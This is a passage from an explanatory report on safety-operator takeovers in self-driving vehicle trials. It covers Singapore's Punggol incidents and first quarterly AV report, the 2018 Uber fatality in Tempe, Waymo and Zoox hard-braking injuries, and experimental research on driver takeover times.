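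LTA's data show that the system had detected both pedestrians and was tracking them continuously, contrary to Stomp's report that the vehicle had seemingly failed to detect the child. LTA noted that the pedestrians had been standing still for some time, and the system may have wrongly predicted that they would keep waiting.

### What the system would have done alone

The girl was unhurt, but this does not show whether the system would have avoided her by itself. At least three responses kept her and the vehicle apart: the system's, the operator's and her own. Without the operator, the vehicle might have passed closer to her, or hit her if the system's braking and steering were too weak. It might also have stopped before reaching her, if the system had braked harder a moment later after registering another step.

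The vehicle's records can narrow this down. They may show the path and the braking that the system had planned when the operator took over. But a driving system keeps revising its plan as new sensor data arrive, and after the takeover those revisions no longer controlled the vehicle. Someone would have to run the software forward from that moment to find out what it would have done.

The girl's behaviour is harder to reconstruct. She may have stopped because the vehicle kept coming, or because it swerved. If the operator's extra steering influenced her, a simulation without the operator also has to change what she does, and its result depends on how it models a child at a crossing. The January collision is simpler in this respect because the divider stays where it is whatever the shuttle does, although vehicles in the next lane, if there were any, would raise a similar problem.

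The operators also faced different tasks. In November the operator could see the child and did not have to guess why the vehicle was slowing. The operator braked harder and steered further right, continuing what the system had begun. In January the operator had to stop a manoeuvre that had no visible purpose and replace it with a different one. A takeover is probably less risky when the operator only has to do more of what the vehicle is already doing.

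The November takeover was also easier to justify with the information available at the time. The extra braking and steering seem to have done little harm, whereas wrongly trusting the system could have killed a child. That holds even if a later simulation showed that the system would have avoided her.

LTA restricted the trial before the investigation had finished. It directed Grab to pause testing at such junctions and said it would review whether the response to such scenarios should be adjusted. By December the pause covered all similar junctions with traffic signals and pedestrian crossings, and a review of the vehicles' left turns was pending. After the January collision, LTA announced changes only to the operators' procedures. It did not mention a correction to the software that had registered the object, though Pony.ai may have made one.

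### The first quarterly report

Siow, by then transport minister, outlined the contents of a new series of safety reports on 4 November, the day before the near miss. LTA released the first, the *AV Pulse Report*, on 4 December. The 30 approved vehicles drove 189,300 km in automated mode between January and September, more than half of it (98,700 km) in the third quarter.

Grab's ten Punggol shuttles drove 123,000 km and ComfortDelGro's five drove 54,400 km, according to The Straits Times' *30 self-driving vehicles logged nearly 190,000km on S’pore roads* (2026). The vehicles gave 35,600 rides. Of 2,330 passengers surveyed from July to September, 98% said they felt safe, but this is little evidence about takeovers, since most passengers will never have experienced a difficult one.

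LTA also described seven incidents, which The Straits Times lists in *What happened in the 7 incidents involving self-driving vehicles since July 2026* (2026).

| Date | Company | Incident | LTA's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August | ComfortDelGro | A car hit the shuttle from behind as it left a pick-up point | Shuttle not at fault |
| 13 August | Grab | The vehicle braked at a green light, and two vehicles behind had to brake | Traffic violation; still under review |
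| 25 September | Grab | A car hit the vehicle from behind as it gave way at a pedestrian crossing | Vehicle not at fault |
| 31 October | ComfortDelGro | The shuttle stopped in a yellow box | Traffic violation; software changed, still under review |
| 5 November | Grab | The vehicle turned left as a girl began to cross | Still under review |
| 5 November | ComfortDelGro | The vehicle slowed during a U-turn for an oncoming vehicle | Still under review |
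| 6 November | ComfortDelGro | The vehicle broke off a lane change halfway | Still under review |

The last of these most resembles the January collision. The vehicle abandoned its lane change to let another vehicle pass, then tried again and gave way a second time, so a vehicle behind had to slow twice. The published accounts mention no takeover.

The seven incidents do not include the January collision. The report gives distances from January onwards, but its earliest incident dates from August, probably because a quarterly report covers events from the latest quarter and a few later ones. Four of the seven happened after September, when the distance total ends. Dividing seven incidents by 189,300 km would therefore give a meaningless rate.

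The headline accident figure excludes the collision for another reason. LTA told CNA that it uses the traffic police's definition of an accident, which requires an injury or a death, so that the figure is comparable with the one for human drivers. A damaged bumper does not meet that definition, so the report includes a slow U-turn in November but not the takeover that ended in a collision with a divider. LTA does not appear to have published any further findings on the January collision.

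The comparison with human drivers is also weaker than it looks because the fleet drove only 189,300 km. Singapore had 7,712 accidents involving human-driven vehicles in 2025, or 0.37 per million kilometres, according to The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would have about 0.07 accidents over the fleet's distance. If accidents happen independently at a rate *r* per kilometre, the chance of having none over a distance *d* is e^(−*rd*), or about 93% for a fleet exactly as safe as Singapore's drivers. A fleet with ten times their accident rate would still have about a 50% chance of having no accidents.

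To show with 95% confidence that their accident rate is no higher than human drivers', the vehicles would need to cover about 8.1 million km without an injury. That would take about 20 years at the third quarter's pace. The human accident rate also covers the whole country, while most of the automated driving took place in one suburb. The passenger shuttles had operators aboard, so their record reflects the system and the operator together.

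The published accounts of the report do not give the number of takeovers, which would build up much faster than the number of injuries. In June, Michael Huang, who runs ComfortDelGro's taxi and private-hire business in Singapore, said that manual interventions were declining as the system adapted to local conditions, The Straits Times reported. The system may have been making fewer mistakes. Operators may also have been letting the vehicles complete more odd manoeuvres, which would be a natural reaction to what happened in January. This would prevent some needless takeovers but could also delay the response to a real fault.

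## How false detections are handled: Uber in 2018, Waymo and Zoox since

Developers face much the same trade-off as operators when they decide how much evidence the system needs before it brakes or swerves. If it acts on weak evidence, it will sometimes brake for nothing, but if it waits for confirmation, it will react late to real hazards. Uber had chosen to make its cars wait for confirmation, and in March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Since then, test drivers for Waymo and Amazon's Zoox have suffered whiplash and sprains in cars that braked hard, sometimes for objects that were not there.

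### How a false detection arises

Most robotaxis carry cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Spray, dust and exhaust vapour reflect laser light as solid objects do, so the spray behind a lorry on a wet road can register as an obstacle. Windows and polished metal also cause false detections, because lidar software assumes that each pulse travelled in a straight line. When a pulse reflects off a shop window and hits a parked car, the software places a second car behind the glass. Metal reflects radio waves strongly, so a radar that measures height poorly can mistake a sign above the road for a stopped vehicle.

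The system can also misplace real objects. It has to estimate its own position and heading to work out which lane an object is in. With a heading error of one degree, a post 50 metres ahead appears almost a metre to one side, so a post on the kerb could appear to be in the vehicle's lane. This may have happened at Edgedale Plains.

Even an object in the right place can cause needless braking if the system mispredicts its movement. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who found that automated vehicles often make dangerous stops for harmless objects at the roadside. Predictions depend partly on classification, because a cyclist and a pedestrian at the same spot are likely to move in different directions. When the sensor data are ambiguous, the classification can change several times in a second or two, and the predicted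 path may change with it.

### The price of waiting

The simplest protection against false detections is to act only on an obstacle that appears in more than one scan. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a sensor scans the road ten times a second and that noise has a 10% chance of producing a false obstacle at a given spot in any one scan. The chance of this happening three scans in a row is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. The two extra scans take a fifth of a second, during which a vehicle at 50 km/h travels less than three metres. In general, if the chance of a false alarm in one scan is *q*, requiring *n* scans in a row reduces it to *qⁿ*, while the delay grows only in proportion to the number of extra scans.

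Waiting works this well only when errors are independent from one scan to the next. Spray changes between scans, but a reflection in a window may stay in place for as long as the car is approaching the window. The system could wait a full second and still brake unnecessarily. Comparing sensors may help more, because a window that causes a false detection in the lidar may not cause one in the radar.

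Real emergencies are also rare. If a test car met one every 100,000 km and falsely detected one every 1,000 km, about 99% of its emergency stops would be needless. Counting the two kinds of error is a poor way to decide how cautious the system should be, because a needless stop usually causes only a jolt, while a missed pedestrian may die. Engineers who see so many needless stops in the log will still be tempted to require more evidence before each stop.

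Developers can accept more missed hazards if they expect a safety operator aboard to deal with them. Uber designed its system on that expectation.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

At 9.58 pm, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its automated driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, away from any crossing. The car had been approaching at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, with one operator aboard. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. NTSB investigators used the car's recordings to reconstruct what the system did.

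| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between static and moving along the next lane |
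| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Static and partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; system suppresses emergency action |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the wheel |

Radar detected the woman when the car was about 107 metres away, and the system tracked her until the impact. But each time her classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. Without that record, it could not calculate that she was walking across the road. It relied instead on what objects of each class typically do, which for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane is to move along the lane.

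The software also had no provision for jaywalkers. It could predict that someone would jaywalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators they routinely encountered them, and its training course included motorised dummies that stepped into the road.

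### One second, or 19 metres

The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer steer around the woman as planned. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g or braking that built up faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second. Uber told the NTSB that it had adopted this "action suppression" because it was concerned that false alarms could trigger unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

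The car covered about 19 metres during that second. It slowed from 43.2 to 40.5 mph, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn. According to the recorded speeds, it was about 22 metres from the woman when the second began. Stopping within a distance *d* from a speed *v* requires a steady deceleration of *v*²/2*d*, here about 0.85 g. The software could not brake that hard, but police tests showed that the car could manage 0.92 g on that road, so brakes that reached full force instantly could just have stopped it in time. By the end of the second, the car was less than four metres from her, too close for any brakes to prevent the collision.

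Removing the pause alone would not have prevented the collision. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so it needed more than a second to reach its maximum braking. By a rough calculation, a car that began braking immediately under that limit would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph.

If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, Uber's system was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, instead of braking as hard as it could to reduce the force of the impact. The NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads.

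A milder response would have required less certainty. The system had been tracking something near its path for more than four seconds before it identified an emergency. If the car had started braking 3.9 seconds before the impact at 2 metres per second squared, about as hard as a driver might brake for a red light, it would have reached the same spot about a second later, at about 23 mph, and the woman might have walked clear by then. The same braking for a false detection would have delayed the trip by a few seconds.

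Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the car's brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with this braking system active and the pedestrian moving in 20 slightly different ways. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, obtained a similar result with a real car of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

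### The operator's part

Uber required operators to watch the road with their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. It expected them to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the system had misclassified something. This instruction is more specific than the "if necessary" in most trial rules, but an operator who follows it has very little time left to act.

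The tablet beside the operator showed the route and the car's movement, but gave no warning when the system detected an emergency and began its one-second pause. Even an attentive operator might have assumed that the car was about to brake for the woman, and its slight slowing for the right turn could have reinforced that impression. The alarm sounded only when the pause ended, a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to respond.

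A cabin camera recorded the operator looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log recorded no interaction. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She began to steer when the car was almost touching the woman, and braked 0.7 seconds after it hit her.

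The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin to respond. The car came out of a bend about 74 metres from the point of impact, 3.9 seconds before the collision, and street lights lit the road ahead. The NTSB calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. This seems cautious, because it allowed 2.1 seconds for the car to stop, and a braking car travels only about half as far in that time as it would at constant speed. The operator could probably have braked half a second later and still stopped short.

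An operator watching the road thus had at least two seconds to react, while one relying on the alarm had practically no time. Uber's precaution against false alarms depended on the operator watching the road, but the company did little to check that operators were doing so.

### What the Board said about the operator, company and state

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It called this a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a system that rarely fails. She had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode. Arizona prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

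The Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one, which let it run more cars. The second operator's job was to record events on a laptop, but from the passenger seat they could also spot hazards and remind the driver to pay attention.

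Supervisors could have found the problem from the cabin videos, but they rarely reviewed them. Through the few checks they did make, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

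The Board concluded that insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department contributed to the crash. The state did not require companies to apply before testing with an operator aboard, and it had not introduced a safety-focused approval process when the Board adopted its report 20 months after the crash. The Board recommended that Arizona require each developer to submit a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and have experts assess the plan before issuing a permit. It also found that the pedestrian's decision to cross contributed to the crash, and that drugs had possibly impaired her judgement.

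Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in December 2018. It had removed the pause, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and allowed emergency braking even when it could only soften a collision, not prevent it. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, a second person returned to the passenger seat, and a camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds.

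Uber reported that these changes had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A car stops much sooner at 25 mph than at 45, so the system has more time to gather evidence before it has to brake hard. Uber's result is therefore weak evidence of how often the new software would have braked unnecessarily at the old speed.

### Injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers

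Uber had some reason to worry about sudden braking. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not say how many of these followed needless braking. In another of the 37, an operator took over to avoid an oncoming vehicle and steered into a parked car.

In 2026, the news site TechCrunch analysed injury records that employers submit to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. It found at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in Waymo and Zoox test vehicles in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* reports that 11 of the 2025 injuries were reported by Transdev,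 a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Hard braking caused most of those 11.

Some injuries were serious. One Transdev driver in Phoenix was off work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no known reason. The braking also had no clear cause in at least two other cases, so the system may have detected an obstacle that was not there. Zoox drivers told TechCrunch that their cars braked repeatedly and abruptly, sometimes for road debris that did not exist. SlashGear reports that drivers were still complaining of this in July 2026.

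Other injuries had different causes, and better detection would not have prevented them. A Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work, and the hazard seems to have been real. Some of Zoox's abrupt stops happened because the entire automated system had shut down after an internal fault.

Waymo told TechCrunch that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it had driven with human operators. Zoox said it took injuries to its workers seriously, hard braking was sometimes necessary, and the injuries were minimal compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. The mileage suggests that serious injuries are rare, but it doesn't show how many of the stops were necessary, which matters more for judging the software.

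The records cannot settle that either. OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data* covers only workplaces in certain industries and above certain sizes, and OSHA began to require details of individual cases only in 2024. According to Electrical Contractor's *OSHA Data on Injuries and Illnesses Goes Deep Into Detail*, that requirement applies to some employers with at least 100 staff in industries OSHA designates as highly hazardous. A test driver at a smaller contractor could therefore suffer the same injury without any description of it appearing in the public data. The data also excludes needless stops that injure nobody.

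Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* reports that injuries rose significantly as the companies, Waymo in particular, entered new cities and drove more test miles. Without the mileage for each year, nobody can tell whether the cars braked hard more often per mile. In many cases, "no clear reason" is also the driver's view of the event. The system may have detected a real hazard that the driver missed, and only the sensor data could show whether it did.

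### Collisions from behind, and a missed fire scene

Needless braking also endangers people outside the car. In a chronology it submitted to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Zoox describes two collisions in April 2024 involving test cars with a safety driver aboard. In Las Vegas, a car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake ran into it. Four days later in San Francisco, another Zoox car's software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle coming up quickly from behind. The car braked, and the motorcycle hit it. In both cases, the system misjudged the danger posed by a real road user.

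NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that hard braking by Zoox vehicles contributed to four collisions with vulnerable road users, such as motorcyclists. Three of the collisions caused injuries. Zoox argued that the problems were too rare and minor to count as a safety defect, but in March 2025 it recalled 258 vehicles, having already updated the software. It reported no repeat of the problems after April 2024, and NHTSA closed its investigation.

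Zoox has since had the opposite problem. On 20 June 2026, one of its driverless vehicles, with nobody aboard, drove into thick smoke at a fire scene that had not yet been coned off, then braked hard and tried to steer away. Zoox acknowledges in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) that its software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke in some situations. The recall covered 105 vehicles, and Zoox knew of no other such event.

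The recall report does not give a cause. Software that ignores exhaust vapour and steam to avoid braking for them might also respond slowly to smoke that hides a fire engine. If that happened here, a measure meant to reduce false detections caused the car to miss a real hazard, much as in Tempe.

### Why operators cannot prevent a needless stop

An operator can interrupt a slow lane change partway through but has almost no time to intervene in hard braking. The system commands the brakes electronically, and the operator has no reason to expect braking on an empty road, so the first sign is usually the deceleration itself. By the time the operator has felt it, checked the road and moved a foot, the jolt that injures necks may already be over.

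Under Uber's original limit on how quickly braking could build up, a car that started braking for a false detection would lose about 9 km/h in the first second. Under the limit Uber adopted after the crash, with the same maximum braking force, it would lose about 21 km/h. The faster build-up gives a real pedestrian a much better chance but makes a false alarm harder on the people in the car and on anyone following closely.

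Cancelling a needless stop also requires an awkward movement. Uber's operators could switch the system off by steering, braking, accelerating or pressing a red knob on the console. Braking would prolong the stop, so the operator would have to reach for the knob or the accelerator while the deceleration pushed them against the seat belt. The operator would also need to be certain that the road was clear. If the driver of the Waymo car that braked for children had accelerated without seeing them, the car could have hit the children.

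Keeping the hands close to the wheel makes a takeover faster but risks injury. In another case that SlashGear describes, a Waymo car unexpectedly reversed, and its fast-turning steering wheel caught the test driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack.

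## Experiments on how fast and how well people take over

Drivers usually steer or brake two to three seconds after a takeover request, and professional test drivers have responded to alerts in less than one second. In both cases, the drivers had a clear reason to act. Researchers have hardly studied takeovers in which the driver interrupts a manoeuvre they cannot explain, as happened at Edgedale Plains, so any estimate for that situation has to rely on experiments with other kinds of takeover.

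### The stages of a takeover

To take over, a driver has to notice that something has happened, understand what it means, decide what to do, and move their hands or feet to the controls. They then have to bring the car back to a safe speed and position. These stages overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is wrong.

Most experiments measure takeover time, which runs from the takeover request, or from an event such as the car ahead braking, until the driver first steers or brakes. Many researchers define the first input as turning the wheel by two degrees or pressing the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. Takeover time leaves out the stabilising stage, so a driver who wrenches the wheel after one second scores better than one who steers smoothly after two.

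*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to avoid the collision.

Safety operators probably spend their takeover time differently from the drivers in most experiments, who are often reading or watching a video when the takeover request comes. An operator already has their eyes on the road and their hands near the wheel, so they should notice and move quickly, but they may take much longer to understand an odd manoeuvre and decide whether to stop it. Takeover time also does not measure how well the driver took over.

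### After a takeover request

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time over 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds. But the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular takeover. Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study to find out what causes the differences.

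| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for traffic each come from five studies or fewer. Drivers with a longer time budget take over more slowly, mainly because they have time to check their mirrors and settle into a driving position first. A short takeover time may therefore be a sign of danger, and several studies found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered too hard.

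Takeover times vary widely when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 people aged 20 to 52 in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), according to Claims Journal (2017). They received takeover requests every 30 to 45 seconds in normal motorway driving, sometimes while doing another task, and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to respond. The other task made them slower and less consistent. Someone who takes 25 seconds on a clear motorway could probably respond much faster in an emergency. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Stanton argues that designers need to allow for the whole range of response times instead of the average.

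Slow responses are also a problem in emergencies. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers with no other task and little traffic took 2.58 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 0.97 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits reaction times, about one takeover in 20 would have taken longer than 4.4 seconds. Heavy traffic raised the average to 3.52 seconds.

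In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time drivers need. Experimenters usually measure the time budget from the takeover request to the collision, so it has to cover the takeover time and the evasive manoeuvre. Recommended budgets ranged from 5 to 15 seconds in the 11 experiments the review lists as examples, and many researchers use 7 seconds as a standard. From ten of these experiments, the review calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average of 6 more seconds to deal with the hazard.

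Those 6 seconds partly reflect which time budgets the researchers chose to test. In 8 of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. The researchers might have recommended longer budgets if they had tested them.

A later experiment gives firmer support for a similar figure. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, had 57 people in a simulator take over at 100 km/h with a crash 7 seconds ahead. They had to move into the left lane, pass the crash and return. Safety and comfort were best when about 5 to 6 seconds remained after the driver's first deliberate input, though many drivers managed with less. But a driver who interrupts a lane change next to a divider may have only a quarter of that time.

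### Hazards the system misses

When the system misses a hazard, it gives no warning, and the driver has to recognise the danger unaided. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the average takeover time gives a rough estimate for someone in an operator's position. For a driver who is supervising the system, has no other task, hears and feels no request, and is at most eight seconds from a collision, the natural logarithm of the takeover time *T* is

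ln *T* = 1.062 − 0.466 = 0.596,

so *T* is about 1.8 seconds. If the driver also has to allow for other road users, the formula adds 0.182 to the logarithm, and the time rises to about 2.2 seconds. Only 34 of the 520 conditions involved no request at all, so these estimates have thin support. They also assume that the need to act is clear.

Takeover depends heavily on how obvious the failure is. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, put drivers in a simulated car that steered itself round a bend. Partway through each 15-second trial, the steering developed a constant error, and the car began to drift towards the edge of the road. The drivers received no alert and took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel. The error ranged from negligible to large enough to require rapid action.

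Drivers reacted more slowly and less consistently when the car drifted gently. A memory task, in which they listened for particular letters, also affected their responses. According to Mole and colleagues, the few earlier experiments of this kind found that drivers respond to an obvious and fairly critical steering failure in about one to two seconds, though they may take considerably longer to steady the car.

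A car that drifts gently takes longer to reach the edge of the road, so a slower reaction can be just as safe. Mole and colleagues therefore measured how much time was left before the car would leave the road. Their model, which includes variation between drivers and within each driver's responses, predicts that a high proportion of takeovers would be unsafe in plausible failures.

Two other simulator studies had similar results. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people supervising hands-off driver assistance made their first manoeuvre later and with less time left before a collision than when they drove manually. Most of the manual drivers acted in anticipation of the hazard. A supervising driver has a reason to wait, because the system may be about to respond. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, which tested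 malfunctioning driver assistance, put the upper limit of the steering reaction time at 1.74 seconds. It also concluded that drivers are generally unsuited to spotting a fault by comparing what the car does with what it should do. Safety operators have to make this comparison throughout a shift, although unlike most drivers they train for it.

### Takeovers on real roads

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) is the largest study of takeovers on real roads, without the artificial emergencies of a simulator. The study includes 16,446 video clips of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance in 99 car models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before and after the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car.

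In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the assistance switched off. The typical gap was 0.08 seconds, and it depends partly on how each car's controls work. The gap matters to an investigator reading a log because the driver may have started responding slightly before the recorded disengagement.

Danger often continued to grow after the driver took control. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 takeovers in which the gap was still closing when the assistance switched off, the lowest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after that moment than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. Wang and Zhou estimated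 that half of these conflicts took more than about two seconds to resolve.

This does not show that the drivers made things worse. They often took over because the gap was closing, and it would have kept closing for a while whatever they did. Time to collision can fall while a driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. If the gap is *s* and the closing speed is *c*, time to collision starts to rise only when the car brakes harder than the one ahead by more than *c*²/*s*, but half that difference is enough to prevent a collision. For example, if the gap is 20 metres and closing at 5 metres per second, and the car ahead holds a constant speed, a driver who brakes at between 0.625 and 1.25 metres per second squared will avoid a collision, although time to collision will fall at first.

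Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 97 of them, the car was closing fast on a vehicle that was visible in the video but missing, late or wrong in the recorded sensor data. Some of these were probably missed hazards. The recordings don't show which component failed or what would have happened if the driver had left the assistance on.

Like safety operators, these drivers supervised the system on public roads and could take over without a request. But they were not trained operators, and many had volunteered recordings made with openpilot, an open-source driver assistance kit. People who install such a kit may know far more about how it behaves than the average driver does.

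### Watching the hazard but expecting the car to avoid it

A driver can see a hazard in good time and still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments that Volvo ran with 106 drivers on a test track. The drivers supervised a car that drove itself behind another vehicle for 30 minutes without difficulty. The vehicle in front then pulled out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag directly ahead.

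The researchers kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel with reminders, and explicitly told them about the system's limits and their own responsibility. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. After the car had driven faultlessly for half an hour, they had good reason to expect it to deal with the object.

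An eye-tracking camera can detect when a driver looks away, as the Tempe operator did, but it can't detect that a driver looking straight at a rubbish bag is waiting for the car to steer round it. An operator who knows the system sometimes misses stationary objects is better protected than one who has only been told to stay alert.

Trial operators see the system make mistakes, so they are less likely to trust it as fully as Volvo's participants did, but they can also trust it too little. In Volvo's experiments, drivers did not take over from a dangerous system because they expected it to act safely. In January, if LTA's simulation is right, the Punggol officer stopped a safe manoeuvre because it looked like an error. Better attention would not have prevented either mistake, because the drivers and the officer needed a more accurate idea of what the system would do next.

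### Steering just after control changes hands

Drivers who know what to do may still steer badly at first. Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016) tested this in a real car in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*. According to Stanford University's account (Kubota, 2016), 22 drivers repeatedly drove a 15-second course on a track, with a straight and a lane change. After each run, the car drove itself back to the start.

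After four normal runs, the researchers made the steering much more sensitive by changing the ratio of steering-wheel angle to front-wheel angle from 15:1 to 2:1. This imitated a rise in speed, since a faster car needs less steering for the same lane change. The drivers knew about the change and could try out the steering on the straight, but they still steered too much or too little and wobbled the wheel as they corrected. After ten runs, the researchers restored the normal ratio, and the drivers turned the wheel too little.

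Drivers needed practice to adjust to a change in the steering's sensitivity, even though they knew about it in advance. A change in how heavy the wheel felt did not cause this problem. None of the drivers missed the lane change, and the change in sensitivity was far greater than a shuttle operator would normally encounter, so the effect on a trained operator at 40 or 50 km/h is probably small. But a few extra degrees of steering matter more beside a divider than on an open track. An operator who last drove the vehicle that morning, slowly leaving the depot, has also had no recent practice at the speed of the takeover.

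### Professional test drivers

California's testing reports contain the best-known figures for trained people. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed reports covering September 2014 to November 2015. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave exact reaction times for 652 system failures. The average was 0.83 seconds at Google and 0.84 seconds at Mercedes-Benz, both less than a third of the average in Zhang and colleagues' collection.

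The two averages measure different things. California's rule counted the time from when the system alerted the driver to a failure until the driver took manual control. According to Dixit and colleagues, this leaves out the time needed to perceive a danger. The rule also set no starting point for drivers who took over without an alert. The companies measured and reported the times themselves, and some gave only upper limits such as "less than one second", which Dixit and colleagues could not use.

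Later figures are similar. In 2019, Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. In their review, Liang and colleagues put the overall average at 1.14 seconds and attribute the gap between this and the experimental average to the difference between real cars and simulators. Training could explain the gap equally well. Test drivers are also supposed to watch the road, while many participants in experiments have a task that takes their eyes off it.

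Frequent failures do not seem to explain the fast responses. Mercedes-Benz's cars disengaged almost once a mile and Google's about once every 900 miles, yet the two companies' drivers took the same average time to respond. Google's drivers evidently stayed ready for alerts even though they were rare.

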